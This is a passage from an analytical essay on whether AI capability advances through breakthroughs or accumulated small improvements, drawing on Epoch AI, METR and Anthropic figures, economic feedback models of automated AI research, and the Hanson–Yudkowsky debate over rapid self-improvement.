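On three mathematics and science benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning had the same effect as about ten times more training computation. That is a large gain for one approach, possibly larger than the transformer's on those tests. But by Lifland's figure, training computation already grows 4.5-fold a year, so it would increase tenfold in about 18 months anyway. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

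The jump also looks small next to those that AI Impacts found in other technologies, where a large jump was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. Between March 2023 and June 2024 the record rose by about 3 points a year. At that pace 12.7 points would have taken a little over four years, so the jump was worth less than four years of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives a faster pace of 8 points a year for the longer period before April 2024, and by that measure the jump was worth about one year. However, measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them look smaller in a field that is already improving quickly.

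The lasting change in pace may matter more than the jump. Since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. But the two rates cover different periods. The last record among models without reasoning training dates from February 2025, and companies have spent far more since then. Epoch AI also dates the acceleration to around April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, so more computation and better data may explain part of the acceleration.

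The newest evidence is harder to check. On 5 November 2026 the research organisation METR published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### When a steady rise gives a sudden score

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more abruptly than the Epoch Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems on unfamiliar games without telling them the rules. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best AI score of 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Its later posts report that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July on the foundation's standard setup, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Over the same six months, the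 record on the index rose from 158.6 to 166, which is close to its usual pace.

These figures are compatible because a test score doesn't rise in a straight line with ability. A common formula is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

k determines how sharply the score rises. The table uses a difficulty of 165 and a k of 0.5, which roughly reproduce the March and September scores. Ability rises by 3 points from one row to the next, which is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

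| Ability | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 155 | 0.7% |
| 158 | 3% |
| 161 | 12% |
| 164 | 38% |
| 167 | 73% |
| 170 | 92% |

Someone who followed only the benchmark would see almost no change for months, then a leap, then almost no change again. The formula doesn't fit perfectly, since Opus 5 scored 30%, about twice what the formula gives for its place on the index. Companies may also have worked on this kind of game once the benchmark was public. Scores also depend on the setup. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% using features that OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks.

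The leap in the score can still matter even if the index is steady, because the leap may be what makes an AI useful, as in the job with fifty steps. The index may also hide real jumps, because averaging many tests smooths out a sudden gain on a few of them.

### Whether these breakthroughs were basic research

The transformer and reasoning training both count as breakthroughs if one idea explains most of the effect of each. Neither looks like basic research under the OECD's definitions, because both had a practical aim. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017, most of them at Google, wanted a better way to process sequences such as sentences, and they tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI developed reasoning training to make its models better at solving problems. The OECD would probably class both as applied research, followed by a great deal of experimental development.

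Hoffmann and colleagues' work on balancing model size against the amount of training text is harder to classify. They looked for a general regularity, as a scientist would, but their aim was to help developers use a training budget well, which makes it applied research too. Filtering web pages is mostly experimental development if it requires new techniques. Otherwise, it often isn't R&D at all.

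All this work built on earlier research that had less to do with products. Neural networks began in the 1940s as a mathematical model of nerve cells, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning training, drew heavily on psychologists' studies of how animals learn. As with the transistor, basic research supplied some of the ideas, and applied research produced the advance that people noticed.

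### How Hanson's and Yudkowsky's expectations have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating the distant future, but some of what they expected along the way can now be compared with events.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Record so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does AI improve mainly through hardware or algorithms? | Mostly cheaper hardware and more knowledge | Mostly algorithms, and a 2008 desktop might be able to run a human-level mind | Closer to Hanson |
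| Do better methods come from many small ideas? | Yes | A few deep insights could matter most | Closer to Yudkowsky for training methods |
| Will hand-written databases of facts lead to capable AI? | Promising | No | Yudkowsky was right |
| Will copies of human brains come before AI? | Slightly more likely than not | No | Yudkowsky was right |
| Will AI projects be able to share improvements? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with difficulty | Hanson was right |

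Hanson's best prediction was about sharing, because sharing affects whether one team can get far ahead. Nearly every leading company now uses transformers, so an improvement that works for one usually works for others. Reasoning training spread quickly too. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model that scored higher than o1-preview on the index, though lower than o1. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was only two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

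Hanson's predictions about breadth were less accurate. He expected widely useful insights to be rare and to need many supporting advances. The transformer did need them, including fast chips and huge collections of text, but this one design, with modest changes, now handles language, computer code, images and speech. That is much closer to a single general method than his comparison of AI to a nation's economy would suggest.

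Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computation. It accounts for roughly half of the progress in the estimates above, and the best methods seem to need enormous amounts of it. No small team with an ordinary computer has come close to the leading companies. He replies that researchers rely on so much computation because they haven't found better algorithms. That could be true, but it makes his view hard to test, since the view would be consistent with any amount of computation.

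His central prediction, that AI would leap from ordinary to overwhelming ability within weeks or hours, hasn't come true. That is only weak evidence against it, because he expected the leap to come from AI that improves itself, and people still directed most AI research in 2026.

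## Whether automated research could speed AI up without a breakthrough

AI could improve much faster through small advances alone if AI systems made most of them. A company can't hire and train a hundred times as many researchers in a year, but it might run a hundred times as many copies of a program that does research. This could work especially well if Hanson is right that most progress comes from small advances, because the copies could make progress without a rare idea. But improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Research may also need things that extra researchers can't supply, such as computers for experiments.

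### How the feedback works

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. A simple model of research on it is:

growth rate of A = c × (research input)^p × A^(−q)

Here c is a constant. This is Charles Jones's equation for new ideas in another form. The exponent p (his λ) measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and q (his 1 − φ) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so research input doubles too. (This assumes that methods that save computation in training also save it when the finished model runs.) Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by:

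2^p × 2^(−q) = 2^(p − q)

When p is 0.6, the multiplier is about 1.07 if q is 0.5, so progress speeds up, and about 0.81 if q is 0.9, so progress slows down. The table keeps p at 0.6 and starts with a doubling time of eight months, Ho and colleagues' estimate for the years up to 2023.

| Time taken | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
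| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Tenth doubling | 4 months | 8 months | 52 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 5 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |

When q is 0.5, progress accelerates without a breakthrough, but only mildly, and much more slowly than in Yudkowsky's leap within weeks or hours. The acceleration would be much sharper if p exceeded q by more. With a difference of 0.5, the tenth doubling would take about 11 days.

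Nobody knows p and q precisely enough to say which column is right. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI cites earlier estimates for several kinds of software. These suggested that self-sustaining acceleration was about as likely as not, if research needed only researchers' effort.

### When computing power runs short

Erdil and Barnett think that AI research needs computation as well as researchers, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. They point out that AI has had both the fastest growth in computation for experiments and the fastest algorithmic progress of the software fields they compare. Each has grown about three- or fourfold a year.

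How much a shortage of computing power would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can take the place of another. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computers. At 1 or above, enough researchers can make up for any shortage. The essay cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is:

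research input = (½ × labour^(−0.43) + ½ × computing power^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and only research labour grows.

| Research labour | Research input |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 |

As labour grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero. That leaves (½)^(−2.33), or about 5, so even unlimited research labour raises research input only fivefold.

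In the feedback model with p at 0.6, five times the research input makes efficiency grow about 2.6 times as fast. But research input can't rise any further, while improvements keep getting harder to find, so with q at 0.5 the growth rate would return to its starting level once efficiency had risen about sevenfold. That sevenfold rise would take around 14 months, compared with 22 at the old pace. Erdil and Barnett similarly expect an acceleration from software alone to fade before efficiency has risen tenfold.

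The strongest reply is that the elasticity of 0.7 comes from factories, and AI research may be different. Even a highly skilled worker can't stamp a car door without a press, but a better researcher can choose a more informative experiment, stop a failing one early or try an idea on a small model first. The limit also depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited labour raises research input twofold at an elasticity of 0.5, fivefold at 0.7 and 512-fold at 0.9. Erdil and Barnett accept that the elasticity for AI research could be 1 or more, though they consider it unlikely.

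Direct evidence is poor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, reports that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation from changes in their relative prices, with inconclusive results. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A company that uses so much computation this way presumably can't easily replace experiments with more thought. Small experiments can also mislead, as they would have understated the transformer's advantage over older networks, which grew with scale.

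Another reply is that if training becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same number of chips. This helps less if useful experiments have to get larger as the best models do, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they have to.

The number of chips isn't fixed in practice either. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips. But factories and power stations take time to build, so an acceleration that depends on new chips would probably take years rather than weeks.

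### Which advances AI can make

AI may also speed up some parts of research but not others. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the computation. If AI research cut the first process's computation to almost nothing, total efficiency would only double, because the second process would use as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of fast progress that ends when the neglected part accounts for most of the computation. Some methods also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use of the chip.

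They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, such as in making a program run faster. It may help less with a new architecture, which developers can judge only by training large models. That weakens the case for speeding AI up without breakthroughs. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, two changes accounted for most of the measured gain in training efficiency, so AI that found only small improvements might soon use up the best ones. But an AI system that tried many small ideas might find a large one.

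### Broad automation or research

Erdil and Barnett go further and argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, even once it can do research. By their calculation, all R&D accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Companies also have less reason to use AI for research because some of the benefits spill over to others.

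They still think growth could become ten times as fast as it is today, or faster, if AI did most people's work, because the larger economy could invest in more machines and computers. They also accept that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim that automating everything else would add more.

They also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it greatly speeds up research, because an AI that could do all of a medical scientist's job could also do many other jobs. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judged that AI could do only six with abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The rest need manual work, equipment or long cooperation with other people.

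This is more convincing for medicine than for AI research, which mostly takes place on computers. So far the order looks different from the one they predicted. AI companies report that AI does a large part of their research. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

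AI capability could still jump even if the argument about economic value is entirely right. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so it could become several times faster before the change was visible in growth statistics.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. They estimate that in American business since 1950, people have got better at their tasks by about 0.5% a year while machines have improved about five percentage points faster, so growth comes from moving tasks from people to machines.

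If AI did some tasks in unlimited quantity, output would rise by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of costs and σ is the elasticity. (With s at 0.5 and σ at 0.7, this gives the same fivefold limit as the example of research labour.) Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%. If that happened over ten years, it would still add about 4% a year to growth.

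Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as production. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output per person is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

The slow start isn't due to weak feedback. In a simplified version of their model, growth speeds up whenever a measure of feedback is above 1, and their estimate is 1.4. The time until output becomes infinite is:

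1 ÷ ((feedback − 1) × initial growth rate) = 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.014) = about 178 years

Infinite output is impossible, but the formula shows how much the timing depends on the initial growth rate. In the table above, algorithmic efficiency initially grows by about 100% a year, and p − q replaces feedback − 1 in the formula. If p − q is 0.1, the formula gives about ten years until efficiency becomes infinite. Feedback that takes generations to transform an economy could therefore transform AI software much sooner.

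History gives the weak-links view some support. In a separate 2026 paper, quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones writes that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet over the same half-century, long-run growth in US income per person stayed at about 2% a year.

But a model fitted to that history may miss what is new about AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. It has a single stock of ideas for every kind of task, so AI research can't speed up AI without speeding up everything else. It also relies on decades of data and gives no special weight to the rapid progress of the last few years. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, and suggests adding digital workers to the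 model, since their number could grow much faster than the human workforce. He admits it is far easier to propose such changes than to build a model with them.

Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on their assumptions. When they suppose that AI gives research productivity a one-time boost of 25%, output is 22% higher after twenty years instead of 4%. They call the paper very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had already automated. Their forecast is a reasonable guide to an economy that keeps automating as it has before, but it is little help in predicting AI capability, which could rise quickly while output stayed close to its trend.

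### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is in AI research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and took three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that p and q are about equal. Efficiency then keeps accelerating only if each doubling of it more than doubles research effort.
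2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% or so, since 4.5 rises of that size, compounded continuously, amount to a doubling.

To estimate the actual figure, they used an Anthropic survey in which engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, well short of the 100% that self-sustaining acceleration would need.

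The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on what engineers said about themselves. In a METR survey that the paper also cites, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The 15% threshold may also be too high. It falls to about 9% if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, and to about 7% if efficiency grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs that effort is growing faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. Their conclusion is fair, but the numbers are too uncertain to make it more than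 a best guess.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or worked closely with people. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

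Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, including Slack messages. They measure who does the work, not how fast AI improves. A company could hand 26% of its tasks to Claude and gain little if the remaining tasks took as long as before. The evidence was even weaker earlier in the year, when Anthropic's judgement of how well Claude Opus 4.6 could do researchers' jobs rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

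AI has also started to help decide what to try. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. This matters because poor judgement about which ideas to pursue is one reason AI researchers might get stuck on small improvements. Even so, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable.

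Bottlenecks have already appeared. As Claude wrote more of the code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the time the other parts take. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and AI made it instant, the engineer would work only twice as fast. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from a later Anthropic study that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

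The best test of automated research is whether it makes AI improve faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's estimate, published that November, that Anthropic had been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's wider range, which allows for other sources of uncertainty, was 1.3 to 3. METR found that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding.

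Some employees reported a far larger effect in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Both numbers could be right if research has bottlenecks. In the formula for research labour and computing power, 12 times the labour gives about 2.5 times the research input, and with p at 0.6 that makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The close match is partly luck, since the weights, the elasticity and p are all guesses. Employees may instead have overestimated how much the model helped them.

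METR's estimate is the strongest evidence so far that automated research can speed AI up without a breakthrough. Anthropic's researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant, so the acceleration didn't require fully autonomous research. But the faster pace may not be self-sustaining, because the company was also adding staff and computers. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.
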